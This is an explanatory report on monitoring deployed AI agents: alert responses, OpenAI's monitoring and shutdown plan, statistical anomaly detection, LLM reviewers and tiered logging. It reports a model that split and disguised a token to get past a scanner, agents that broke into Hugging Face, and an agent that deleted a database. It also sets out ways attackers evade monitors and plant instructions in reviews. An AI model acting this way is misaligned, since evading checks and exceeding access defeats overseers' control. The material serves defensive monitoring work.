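Suppose an attacker finds wording that makes the agent send $250 refunds to the attacker's card, one a minute, all in one session. A rule notices the first refund within seconds. The loss then depends on the response:

| Response | Refunds the attacker receives | Cost if the alarm is false |
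|---|---|---|
| Notify: a person ends the session 15 minutes later | 15, or $3,750 | Staff lose 15 minutes, and the customer notices nothing |
| Hold: each refund to a different card waits for approval | None | An honest customer waits for the money |
| Stop: software ends the session after the first refund | 1, or $250 | An honest customer loses the conversation and starts again |

Notification is the least harmful response to a false alarm, but it allows the most harm if the problem is real. It therefore suits problems that develop slowly or that staff can reverse.

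A hold can prevent the loss, which makes it the natural choice for irreversible actions. It also delays every legitimate request that matches the rule. If 20 customers a day want refunds on a different card because the old one has expired, all 20 have to wait. Approvers also get tired. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change an agent's action, since a low rate may mean they are approving everything without reading it. It also recommends refusing requests by default when no approver is available, so a customer who asks at midnight may have to wait until morning.

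Deployers can reduce the number of holds by reserving them for riskier actions. IMDA describes how Tencent does this in CodeBuddy, its coding agent. CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. A developer can approve a type of command permanently, but CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command of that type looks suspicious. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm them.

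An automatic stop is fast and doesn't need anyone to be awake, but a mistaken stop harms users. A customer reporting a broken kettle has to explain the problem again. A developer may lose hours of an agent's work, and a stop halfway through a task can leave a refund paid but the order still marked as open. Anyone who learns what triggers the stop can also use it to disrupt the service. A pause that preserves the session does less harm than ending it, because the user can carry on once somebody has checked the alarm.

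Simple arithmetic shows when stopping automatically is worth it. In the example, an automatic stop saves $3,500 compared with notifying a person. Let a wrongful stop cost $50 in staff time and goodwill, and let p be the rule's precision, the share of flagged sessions that turn out to be harmful. Stopping pays when

p × 3,500 > (1 − p) × 50

which is true when p is above about 1.4%. If the only available switch turns off customer service for everyone, at a cost of $20,000, the same calculation requires a precision of about 85%. Phipps makes the point with a factory: shutting the entire plant because one machine has a fault is very disruptive, so the operator should be able to stop and restart that machine alone.

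But the narrowest stop isn't always enough. If the retailer ended each session after its first bad refund, the poisoned review would still cause one in every new session. The retailer would do better to switch off the refund tool in all sessions and let the agent keep answering questions until someone finds the review.

### OpenAI's design of August 2026

OpenAI has published an unusually specific plan for connecting alerts to action. It drew up the plan for its own research systems after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and described it on 26 August in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. At its centre are monitors that read a model's written reasoning together with its tool actions, looking for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. The response then goes as follows:

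1. When a monitor brings concerning activity to light, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment.
3. If they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. If nobody answers within a short time, software will end the evaluation. OpenAI was still building this step in August.

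The third step changes what staff have to prove. Without it, an engineer who gets an alert at night may hesitate to shut anything down until there is firm evidence of a problem. Under OpenAI's rule, the engineer pauses the system unless there is firm evidence that nothing is wrong. Pausing is easier for a laboratory than for a shop, because a paused evaluation delays research, while a paused customer-service agent on a busy Saturday leaves customers waiting.

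The time limits are also long compared with how fast agents act. If staff used both in full, an hour would pass between the monitor's finding and the pause. An attacker taking $250 a minute would have $15,000 by then, and PocketOS's database would have been gone for all but the first nine seconds. The limits make sense for activity that builds over hours or days. OpenAI writes that safeguards must work at the speed of the agents, and its stated end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

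OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra-class models, its next generation, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. OpenAI is also adding signals that don't depend on the model's reasoning: sensors on individual machines, detectors for unusual network traffic, and tripwires (decoys that no legitimate task should touch). Automated probes regularly test whether these controls work.

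A retailer probably can't copy the whole plan, since it would need staff on call around the clock and might not have access to the model's reasoning. It could cheaply copy the tripwires, such as a fake customer account in the order database. The account has no real owner, so an agent that opens it is either malfunctioning or following somebody's hidden instructions.

### Watching the whole sequence

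A rule that examines one action at a time can miss an agent that reaches a forbidden result through permitted steps. OpenAI learned this from the same long-running model that published its results on GitHub. In another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the software that ran the evaluation. A scanner detected an authentication token (a string that works like a password) and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running, so the complete string never passed through the scanner. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

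OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the full sequence of actions in a session for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and resumes the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often. The user is a sensible first reviewer here because they are an employee who set the task and usually know what it should involve, but a shopper would be a poor choice because they may be the attacker.

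To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and that all the misses were low severity. It gives no counts, and it notes that the model didn't necessarily misbehave in the same way in the replays. One of the misses it rated low severity was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command did no harm because it timed out. The test supports watching whole sequences, but it can't show how often such a monitor would fail.

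### Giving someone the authority to act

The strongest objection to live monitoring is that an alert achieves little if the person who receives it can't or won't act on it. For example, on 27 June, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the company's research network. Responders traced it to an evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

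Faster alerts wouldn't have changed that decision. OpenAI's remedy is to set out in advance which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also building tools to find and halt evaluations by task or type of agent, because people with permission to stop a run must first be able to find it. Many companies may have a similar gap. IT Brew cites a survey of IT leaders by WanAware, which sells observability software. Nine in ten were confident of finding a rogue agent, but only 26% expected to know its effects within minutes.

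The retailer can settle most of this in a one-page document. The person on call at night may switch off the refund tool without asking anyone, because a mistake would at worst delay some refunds. Shutting down the whole agent might need a manager's agreement, but after a set time the person on call can go ahead without it. Only someone who has read the traces should turn the refund tool back on. If nobody answers the alert within ten minutes, software switches the tool off. The retailer should then test the arrangement by triggering a rule on purpose one night and timing how long refunds take to stop.

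## How anomaly detection works on AI traffic

Anomaly detection could alert the retailer to an attack that nobody on its staff had imagined. It would also flag many harmless sessions, because it measures how far a session departs from the baseline, which is only loosely related to whether the session does harm.

Anomaly detection methods fall into four families, and those that examine more of each session cost more to run. Control charts track a single count. Drift tests compare the mix of sessions in two periods. Outlier scoring reduces several features of a session, or its text, to one number. The most expensive method is to have a language model read the whole session.

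### Control charts on counts

A control chart tracks one number over time and raises an alarm when that number leaves the range expected from ordinary variation. Here the number is tool calls per session, which even a basic security log can supply. Suppose the retailer's agent has taken on more work since the broken kettle, and a normal session now averages 20 tool calls, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much sessions vary) of 5.

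The simplest version, a Shewhart chart, tests each session separately. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the mean, which here is 20 + 3 × 5 = 35 calls. A session with 40 calls triggers an alarm, but an attacker who keeps every session at 29 calls never triggers one.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart detects smaller shifts that persist. After each session it updates a running average:

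z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_(t−1)

Here x_t is the number of calls in session t, λ is a weight between 0 and 1, and z starts at the normal mean. With λ = 0.2, the newest session contributes 20% of the average, the one before it 16%, and so on down. An average varies less than single sessions do, so its limit can be tighter. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of teaching notes, derives the standard deviation of z, which gives a three-sigma limit of

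20 + 3 × 5 × √(0.2 / (2 − 0.2)) = 20 + 15 × 1/3 = 25

| Session | z if every session has 29 calls | z if every session has 24 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| 1 | 21.80 | 20.80 |
| 2 | 23.24 | 21.44 |
| 3 | 24.39 | 21.95 |
| 4 | 25.31 (alarm) | 22.36 |

Sessions of 29 calls trigger the alarm at the fourth session, although each is well below the single-session limit of 35. Sessions held at 24 calls never trigger it, because the average approaches 24 and stays below 25. This gap mainly helps someone who can control the count exactly, because if ordinary traffic rose to an average of 24 and kept its usual spread, random variation would soon push z above 25.

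The limit of 25 suits a chart that has been running for a while. When a chart has just started, z has had little chance to vary, so the exact limit is lower. The Montana notes recommend the exact limit for the first few sessions because early problems show up much faster with it. In this example, the exact limit is 23.0 for the first session, 23.8 for the second and 24.3 for the third, so the run of 29s would raise the alarm one session sooner.

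Averaging makes the EWMA chart slower than a Shewhart chart to detect large shifts, according to Rogue Wave's software manual *EWMA*. One session of 40 calls raises z only from 20 to 24. The retailer should run both charts, which takes almost no extra resources.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, closes part of the gap at 24. It adds up the excess over the mean, after subtracting a small allowance from each session:

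S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 20 − 2.5)

The allowance here is half a standard deviation, and the alarm level is five standard deviations, or 25, as in an example in the Montana notes. Each session of 24 calls adds 1.5 to the sum, and the seventeenth raises the alarm. Sessions of 22 calls never raise it, so a smaller blind spot remains. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses a CUSUM to detect slow drift in agents. Each step of a slow drift is easy to predict from the last, so a score based only on recent steps never crosses its threshold.

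These formulas assume that sessions are independent of each other, and the usual three-sigma false alarm rates also assume a roughly bell-shaped distribution. Counts of tool calls may instead have a long tail of legitimate but unusually long sessions. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025), which applies EWMA charts to machine-learning models, describes setting the limit by simulation when the usual assumptions are doubtful. The retailer could do something similar by replaying a month of logs and raising the limit until the number of alarms is tolerable.

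Dilution is a bigger problem in practice. If the attacker runs only every fifth session, with 29 calls each, and the other sessions have 20, z never rises above about 22.7. Separate charts for each customer or payment card would fix this, but most of them would cover only a few sessions. No chart of tool calls will catch the poisoned product review, because a session that sends money to the wrong card can have the usual number of calls.

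### Drift tests

A drift test compares two whole distributions, one from the baseline and one from a recent period. Suppose the retailer sorts sessions by subject. Over several months, 50% were about tracking an order, 30% about products and 20% about refunds. Today the agent handled 200 sessions.

| Subject | Expected | Observed | (Observed − expected)² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order tracking | 100 | 80 | 4 |
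| Product questions | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Refunds | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 14 |

This is the chi-squared test, and its result here is 14. If the true mix were still 50/30/20, chance alone would produce a result of 14 or more on about one day in 1,100, so the retailer can be confident that the mix has changed.

The result depends on the number of sessions as well as the size of the change. With 50 sessions in today's proportions, the total would be 3.5, which would happen by chance about one day in six. With 20,000 sessions, a rise in refunds from 20% to 21%, matched by an equal fall in order tracking, would again give 14. A busy shop that relies on the test alone will therefore get alarms about changes too small to matter. It should also ignore changes below a minimum size, such as five percentage points.

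Drift tests can use any feature that staff can sort into groups, including the tools called, the length of replies and the language of the customer. For free text, a program can group messages by similarity and then compare the sizes of the groups. But the test cannot detect changes within a group. For example, refunds could stay at 20% of sessions even if every refund went to an attacker. Five fraudulent refunds among 200 sessions would also change the proportions too little to detect.

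### Why drift is often harmless

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several reasons why a deployed model's traffic changes: users ask for different things, new kinds of users arrive, the documents behind the answers change, a provider updates the model, or somebody attacks it. The paper treats monitoring as change-point detection, in which the data follow one distribution until some unknown moment and another afterwards. The aim is to detect the change quickly without too many false alarms. The mathematics is the same whatever caused the change, so the test can't distinguish an attack from a harmless shift in what users ask for.

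Harmless causes of a shift in traffic are likely to be more common than attacks. A retailer launches products every few weeks, has a rush of returns after Christmas and sometimes signs a business customer that sends a thousand unusual requests on its first day. Any of these can shift traffic more than a careful attacker would.

How staff respond to an alarm therefore matters more than the choice of test. They should first estimate when the change began and check that time against the configuration change log and the marketing calendar. Then they can split the shift by customer, product and agent version. If the extra refunds come from 300 customers who bought the same new kettle, the kettle is faulty. If they come from two accounts opened yesterday, staff should read those sessions at once.

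### Outlier scores

Outlier scores pick out individual sessions, unlike drift tests, which examine a period. A program turns each session into a list of numbers, such as its length and its counts of refunds and order lookups, and measures how far that list lies from those of normal sessions. This can reveal sessions whose values are ordinary individually but odd in combination.

Suppose refunds and order lookups normally rise together, with a correlation of 0.8, because the agent looks up each order before it pays. One standard measure of the distance from normal, the Mahalanobis distance, is for two features

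D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation, and a and b are the distances of the two counts from their means, in standard deviations. A busy session in which both counts are 1.5 above normal has D² = 2.5, which is unremarkable. If refunds are 1.5 above normal and lookups 1.5 below, D² is 22.5. With features that follow a bell curve, only about one normal session in a thousand would exceed 13.8. The second session stands out because the agent seems to be paying without checking, even though neither count would trouble a control chart. An isolation forest, another cheap method, splits the sessions at random over and over and records how quickly each one ends up alone. Outliers tend to separate early.

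Neither method uses the content of the text, but a detector can do so with text embeddings. An embedding model converts text into a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The detector can then score a session by its distance from the closest sessions in the baseline. For example, a product review that contains instructions to an AI agent might lie far from ordinary kettle reviews.

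Content seems to matter a great deal. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained classifiers to separate attacked sessions from harmless ones. The main dataset covered 80 tasks and contained 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered the inputs to tools, their outputs or both. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Classifiers that used only metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of its response, reached about 0.64. With embeddings of the text, they exceeded 0.89, and the best reached 0.975. Zavrak's explanation is that these attacks mainly change the meaning of what passes between agent and tool and leave the pattern of calls alone.

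The retailer shouldn't expect an outlier score to reach 0.975, because Zavrak's classifiers learned from labelled examples of attacks, which a true anomaly detector doesn't have. The attacked sessions all came from one model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so some of the accuracy may reflect differences between models. The classifiers also worked only on finished sessions, so they are better suited to investigating past sessions than to deciding whether to hold a refund.

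Some detectors score an agent while it works. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* fits a small model to healthy runs, using the text of each step, the agent's uncertainty about its words and data about its actions. The model predicts the next step, and a run that keeps deviating from its predictions gets a high anomaly score. Fitting takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional neural network.

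A monitor that takes little compute does not necessarily raise useful alarms. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor meant to withhold answers that were likely to be wrong. It needed a median of 7 microseconds per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent's own model calls. On three open-weight models it withheld between 13% and 55% of answers, but it chose them no more accurately than random selection. The experiment tested for mistakes, and attacks may leave clearer signs, but a retailer should still compare any such low-compute score with random selection before trusting it.

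Even a good embedding will miss attacks that differ from normal business in one small detail. A refund to card 7731 and a refund to card 4410 have almost the same text, so their embeddings will be almost identical. The fixed rule that compares the refunded card with the card used for the payment catches this immediately. An outlier score therefore works better as an addition to the level 3 rules than as a replacement for them.

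### Review by a language model

A language model can review a session much as an investigator would. The retailer gives the model the agent's standing instructions, the list of tools the agent may use, and the whole session with the source of each piece of text. The retailer then asks whether the agent did anything that neither the customer nor the retailer had requested. The model returns a verdict, a severity and the numbers of the steps that support the verdict, so that a person can check those steps. The review follows no formula, and its quality depends on the model, the wording of the question and the completeness of the record.

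This is the only one of the four methods that can connect a sentence in a product review with the refund that followed it. It can also clear an unusual but harmless session, such as one in which a customer returns eleven wedding presents.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores of up to 0.95 for language-model judges. F1 combines precision with the share of bad sessions caught, and 1 is perfect. It also reports that isolation forests are efficient but miss differences in meaning. *TrajAD* (2026) found that general-purpose models struggle to tell abnormal runs from normal ones, and that a model trained for the task does better. Its abnormal runs were made by altering correct ones, and the faults it covers include invented tool parameters, endless loops and steps that make sense individually but waste effort overall. A redundant lookup is probably harder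 to recognise than an email full of stolen documents, which may explain some of the disagreement. Neither result shows how a reviewer would perform against a determined attacker.

*Trajectory Guard* describes the judges as too slow for real-time use, at 556 to 734 milliseconds, and presents a small neural network that takes 32 milliseconds and scores 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic tests. Whether half a second is too slow depends on the action. A customer who has already waited six seconds for a reply would hardly notice another half second before a refund, but reviewing every call from an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls would add minutes. Cost also limits the use of judges, since each review requires another model to read the whole session.

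A reviewer has blind spots of its own:

- It can't tell that a refund went to the wrong card unless the session includes the card that paid.
- If it reads one session at a time, it will miss a pattern spread over fifty of them.
- Text in the session can target the reviewer. An attacker who can plant instructions for the agent can add a line telling any later reader that the refund was authorised.
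- An agent's own explanation may mislead it. Fiddler AI's *How To Detect When A Financial AI Agent Is Behaving Anomalously*, a vendor's guide, warns of the "confident fabricator", an agent that invents a plausible reason for what it did.

The retailer can reduce the last two risks by giving the reviewer the payment records and marking everything from outside as untrusted. It should also test the reviewer regularly with planted attacks.

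### How Google combines cheap and expensive methods

Running a language model on all traffic is expensive, and statistical tests are crude, so a natural design is to run a test on everything and use the model only on what the test flags. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, announced at the Cloud Next conference in April 2026, works this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* described it at the time as combining statistical models with a language model as judge. In September it was in private preview, so customers had to apply for access. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) mention no wider release up to 23 November.

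Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Statistical and lightweight machine-learning models scan all traffic and pick out unusual sessions.
2. A language model examines those sessions and returns a verdict with an explanation in plain language.
3. A closer analysis goes through individual tool calls, their parameters and the state of each execution.

Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes Google's example of an agent that answers questions about a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls its `list_inventory` tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until the user has a copy of the whole catalogue. No call produces an error or openly breaks a policy. The first layer flags the session because it contains so many repetitive calls.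 The second analyzes the exchange and classifies it as systematic scraping of the catalogue. The system issues a finding of "resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95%, and recommends limiting how often that user can call the tool.

The 95% is the system's confidence in one finding. Google Cloud defines the score as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly, on a scale from 0 to 1. It would measure accuracy only if about 95 in every 100 findings with that score were real, and Google's documentation doesn't report whether they are. The documentation also gives no detection rate or false positive rate, so customers have to measure both on their own traffic. Even with a low false positive rate, most alarms would be false if attacks were very rare.

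Copying a catalogue in a single session is also easy for this design to detect. At 100 items a call, 10,000 products take 100 calls, far above the single-session limit of 35 in the earlier example. But a patient user could spread the copying over five sessions of 20 calls, each with an average number of calls. The first layer would not pass those sessions on, so the language model would never read them.

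Any layered system has the same weakness. If the first layer flags 60% of attacks and the model recognises 90% of those, the system catches 54%, and even a perfect model could raise that only to 60%. The poisoned review might be among the 40% that the first layer lets through, since the session contains one search, one refund and a polite reply. The retailer could improve the system by sending the model every session with a refund to a new card, whatever its score, along with a random sample of the rest. The sample would give the retailer an estimate of what the first layer misses.

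Google's system works on copies of the logs and traces, so it doesn't slow the agent down. An application can fetch the findings and use them to block later tool calls or stop a later turn. That would help against someone still working through a catalogue, but it would be too late to stop the first fraudulent refund. The agent must run on Google's platform and keep its telemetry in the United States, and the customer must turn on recording of prompts and replies.

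### Building a baseline

Baselines designed for human staff work poorly for AI agents. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* notes that a 3 a.m. login may be suspicious for an employee but means little for an agent that works all night, and that an agent can contact dozens of services in seconds as part of one task. The article, by a security executive at the vendor Exabeam, recommends a separate baseline for each agent that covers the applications it uses, the data it reads or changes, the processes it supports and the privileges it normally uses.

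For the retailer, the work might go like this:

1. Separate the sessions by agent version and by task, so that refund sessions are compared only with refund sessions.
2. Collect at least four weeks of records, to include quiet nights and busy Saturdays.
3. Remove known incidents, tests and outages, and read a sample of what remains.
4. Calculate the means, spreads and usual combinations from the first three weeks.
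5. Run the detector on the fourth week and have someone investigate every alarm before the detector goes live.

Fiddler warns against collecting a baseline from too little traffic, or from an unusual period such as the end of a quarter, because normal behaviour will then look abnormal later. With a standard deviation of 5 calls, the mean of 25 sessions is typically off by about one call, a fifth of the distance to the EWMA limit. With 400 sessions, it is typically off by a quarter of a call. Fiddler also objects to keeping only a sample of traces, since sampling can hide slow drift. Fiddler sells a product that scores every step, but its objection to sampling is sound for attacks that touch only a few sessions.

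### Renewing it when the agent's tasks change

A baseline goes out of date when the retailer changes the model, rewrites the standing instructions or gives the agent a new tool. Zavrak's experiments suggest how much a detector's performance can then drop. A classifier that used only metadata reached an AUROC of 0.898 when the training and test sessions shared the same tasks, but only 0.640 on tasks that weren't in its training data. It had largely learned which tools go with which task, which helped little once the tasks changed.

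The safest response to a planned change is to start a new baseline and keep the old one for tasks that haven't changed. If the agent begins to handle exchanges in October, exchange sessions will have no history, and comparing them with refund sessions would only produce noise. Until it has a few hundred exchange sessions, the retailer can rely on fixed rules and have a language model or a person review every exchange.

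Gradual change is harder to handle because there is no obvious date to reset the baseline. A common approach is to recalculate it every week from the most recent month of data. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) argues that some adaptation of this kind is unavoidable in multi-agent systems, because the agents drift naturally as they interact and a fixed baseline becomes useless. But the baseline will also adapt to an attacker who changes behavior slowly enough, so the attack may go undetected.

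Suppose the retailer keeps a chart for one business customer and resets its mean each week to the previous week's average, leaving the standard deviation at 5. Someone who controls that account holds every session at 24 calls, just under the limit of 25. The next week's mean is 24 and the limit is 29, so sessions of 28 calls raise no alarm. If they keep adding 4 calls a week, the mean reaches 40 after the fifth reset, twice the original, without the chart ever raising an alarm.

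Keeping the first baseline as a fixed reference prevents this. A second EWMA chart that still used a mean of 20 would have raised an alarm at the second session of the second week. It would also raise alarms when the customer's orders grow legitimately, so someone has to review the sessions and decide whether to accept the new level. This takes a few minutes for each renewal that moves the baseline by more than an agreed amount.

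### Attacks during the learning period

The same problem can exist from the first day. If an attack was already under way while the retailer was collecting training data, the detector learns to treat it as normal. Research detectors usually avoid this by assuming clean data. Zavrak assumes a collection of harmless sessions is available, and *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* trains its detector only on healthy runs. A company with months of unexamined logs can't be sure it has either kind of data.

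A small amount of contamination in the baseline can keep an attacker from being flagged. Suppose one session in ten during the learning period belongs to an attacker and has about 40 tool calls, while the rest average 20 as before. The overall mean rises from 20 to 22, and the standard deviation rises from 5 to about 7.8 because the two groups are so far apart. This raises the single-session limit from 35 to about 45. The attacker's sessions, which a clean baseline would have flagged, now fall below the limit.

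Some statistics are harder to distort this way. The median, the middle value when the sessions are sorted, would move only from 20 to about 20.7 in this example, and measures of spread based on medians are similarly hard to distort. These statistics help only while the attacker's sessions are a small minority. They don't protect an outlier score that compares new sessions with their nearest neighbours, because an attacker's later sessions will be close to the earlier ones.

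The retailer should therefore check the learning data before using it. The nightly searches described earlier, such as the one for refunds to a different card from the one used to pay, don't need a baseline and can run over the whole learning period in an afternoon. A language model can review the sessions at the edges of the distribution, where a high-volume attacker is most likely to be. If the retailer discovers an attack months later and still has the logs, it can remove the attacker's sessions, recalculate the baseline and score the old traffic again.

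## The case for matching the level to the risk

The middle view is that a deployer should choose a level of observability for each system according to what the system can do and how fast. Anomaly detection requires people to renew baselines and investigate alarms, which is too much work for an assistant that helps employees find the holiday policy. But an agent that can delete the customer database needs more than a log that somebody reads the next morning.

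Watching every system equally closely leaves the dangerous ones with less attention than they need, because money and staff for monitoring are limited. Participants in NIST's workshops named the cost of comprehensive monitoring as a barrier, especially for agents that work on long tasks. Rao and colleagues also report that organisations without enough AI experts may struggle to decide what to monitor. If one person handles every alarm, nobody is checking refunds while that person spends ten minutes on a strange question about holidays.

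### Five criteria

Five questions go most of the way to settling a system's level:

1. What do its permissions allow? The deployer should count everything the system's credentials can do, including things its instructions forbid. Hidden text in a document can override an instruction far more easily than it can create a permission.
2. Can anyone reverse its actions? Staff can restore an edited file from a backup, but they can't recall a leaked document. A backup counts only if the agent can't delete it too, as PocketOS's agent did.
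3. How much of its input comes from strangers? Web pages, reviews and attachments count as well as users' messages. A tool that only employees use still reads strangers' text all day if it summarises incoming email.
4. How fast and how often does it act? Speed determines how much harm the system can do before a person steps in. High volume multiplies small losses and makes one bad session harder to notice.
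5. Can anyone respond? If nobody is on call and no software has the authority to stop the system, a live alert achieves little more than a nightly search.

Permissions should come first, because if a system can't do much harm, the other answers hardly matter. Scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and adding up the points would be a mistake, because a less dangerous system can get a higher total. A public chatbot that can only repeat published help pages would score 1 for permissions and 1 for reversibility, but 5 for strangers' input, 5 for volume and 5 because nobody is on call, for a total of 17. An agent with full control of the company's servers, which two developers run a few times a week on their own code while watching it work, would score 5 each for permissions and reversibility and 1 for each of the others. Its total would be only 13, although it could destroy the business and the chatbot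 could hardly do more than embarrass it.

The right level also depends on both how fast an action is and how easily it can be undone. If an action is fast but easy to undo, an alert afterwards may be enough. If it is slow and permanent, a person has time to intervene. Actions that are both fast and permanent need a check before they run.

### The decision rule

The criteria describe the danger, but the deployer still has to decide how much to pay to reduce it. The rule is to move up a level when the loss that the higher level should prevent in a year exceeds what it adds to the year's costs:

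n × d × s > C

| Quantity | Meaning | How well the deployer can know it |
|---|---|---|
| n | Harmful incidents a year | Mostly a guess |
| d | Share of those incidents that the higher level would catch in time and the current level wouldn't | Partly measurable with planted attacks, but only for attacks that staff can think of |
| s | Average loss avoided for each incident caught | Reasonable estimate for refunds with a fixed limit; a guess for leaked data |
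| C | Extra yearly cost of software, storage, staff and false alarms | Reasonable estimate from suppliers' quotes and a trial month |

The least certain number is n, the number of incidents a year, because most deployers will have few or none to count. Two years without an incident are good evidence against a rate of ten a year but weak evidence against a rate of one a year. Even if incidents happen at random at an average of 1.5 a year, there is a 5% chance of having none in two years. A clean record is also evidence only if staff would have noticed any incidents, and a company that rarely reads its logs can't be sure of that.

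It is often easier to turn the rule round and ask how many incidents would justify the expense:

n > C / (d × s)

Suppose the higher level of observability would catch half of all incidents, and its yearly cost equals what it would save by catching four. It pays for itself only if there are more than eight incidents a year. Staff who can't estimate the yearly number may still be able to agree on whether more than eight is plausible.

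The rule works with averages, so it undervalues protection against a single loss that would close the business. It also gives the wrong answer if the company leaves out harm to customers or strangers. And because n is a guess, a team that wants to save money can choose a low one. Someone who doesn't control the system's budget should set n and write down the reasons for it.

The deployer should also compare the higher level with making the system less dangerous. If the retailer lowers the limit on each refund from $300 to $100, it cuts s by up to two thirds, but a person has to handle larger refunds. With the lower limit in place, the higher level may no longer be worth its cost.

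### Three systems

Suppose the retailer runs an internal document-search assistant and a coding agent as well as the customer-service agent.

| | Document-search assistant | Customer-service agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Reads documents that the employee asking could open anyway | Issues refunds of up to $300 | Changes code, servers and the customer database |
| Reversibility | Nothing to reverse unless text leaks outside | Poor once money reaches a stranger's card | Depends on backups that the agent can't reach |
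| Strangers' input | Supplier contracts and forwarded emails | Every customer's message and every product review | Web pages, bug reports and other people's code |
| Speed and volume | As fast as employees type | Hundreds of refunds a day | A whole database in seconds |
| Response | IT staff in office hours | One person on call | A developer by day, often nobody at night |
| Suggested level | 1 | 2 and 3 | 2, 3 and 4, after cutting permissions |

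Protected logs and a nightly search of them are enough for the document-search assistant, because employees could open the same files without it. They are not enough if the assistant searches through one account that can open every file, including payroll, because any employee could then ask for a colleague's salary. The retailer should fix the account's permissions before considering a dashboard.

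The customer-service agent needs fixed rules that can hold a refund, because it handles money and anyone on the internet can write to it. It also needs full traces for investigating bad refunds, but sessions in which a customer only asks where a parcel is could stay at level 1. Anomaly detection is harder to justify here, because the refund limit caps each loss and the card rule already covers the fraud the retailer most fears.

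Anomaly detection is most justified for the coding agent, because its mistakes could cost the retailer more than those of its other systems and could take forms that nobody has written a rule for. But an alert would come too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, so the retailer should first remove the agent's permission to delete data and require approval for other destructive commands. Detection can then deal with slower harm, such as an agent copying customer records for an hour. If the same agent worked on a copy of the code without production credentials, and a developer reviewed each change before release, full traces would probably be enough.

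### The US government's experience with tiers

The US government has tried tiered logging on a large scale, though on ordinary IT systems. In August 2021, after the SolarWinds intrusion, in which attackers got into federal networks through a supplier's software, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-21-31. OMB's *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), to give its full title, ranked types of log by how useful they are for detecting threats and defined four event logging (EL) tiers:

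| Tier | Deadline | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| EL0, not effective | None | The agency fails to keep some or all of the most critical logs |
| EL1, basic | August 2022 | The most critical logs, such as those on credentials, operating systems and cloud accounts; accurate timestamps; near-real-time forwarding to a central system; checks for tampering; an alert when logging stops |
| EL2, intermediate | February 2023 | Logs at the next two levels of criticality; published log formats; readable records of encrypted traffic; wider access for the agency's head security team |
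| EL3, advanced | August 2023 | All remaining logs; automated response plans; software that looks for unusual behaviour on every account; access to all logs for the head security team |

For most types of log, agencies had to keep 12 months of records in active storage and 18 months in cheaper cold storage.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked progress at 23 civilian agencies. Its report *Cybersecurity* (2023) found that only three had reached EL3 by the August 2023 deadline. Another three were at EL1, and the other 17 were at EL0.

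The scoring was part of the reason. OMB had told agencies to start with their high-impact systems and most valuable assets, but an agency reached a tier only when all of its components met every requirement. An official at one agency told GAO that it had completed 98% of the requirements for EL1 and was still rated EL0. Working on the riskiest systems first therefore didn't raise an agency's rating until its minor systems also met the requirements.

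The other obstacles were money, storage, technology and staff. Officials at 17 agencies cited funding or resource constraints, and 17 agencies needed more storage. One agency collected 7 terabytes of logs a day and expected to need 70 to comply. Another estimated the work would take more than nine years without enough extra money for contractors. Twelve agencies had trouble with gaps in their technology or complex older systems, and eight were short of staff for logging.

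The three agencies that reached EL3 were the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work begun before the memorandum, such as consolidating security operations. The National Science Foundation credited close work with its SIEM supplier and a better licence.

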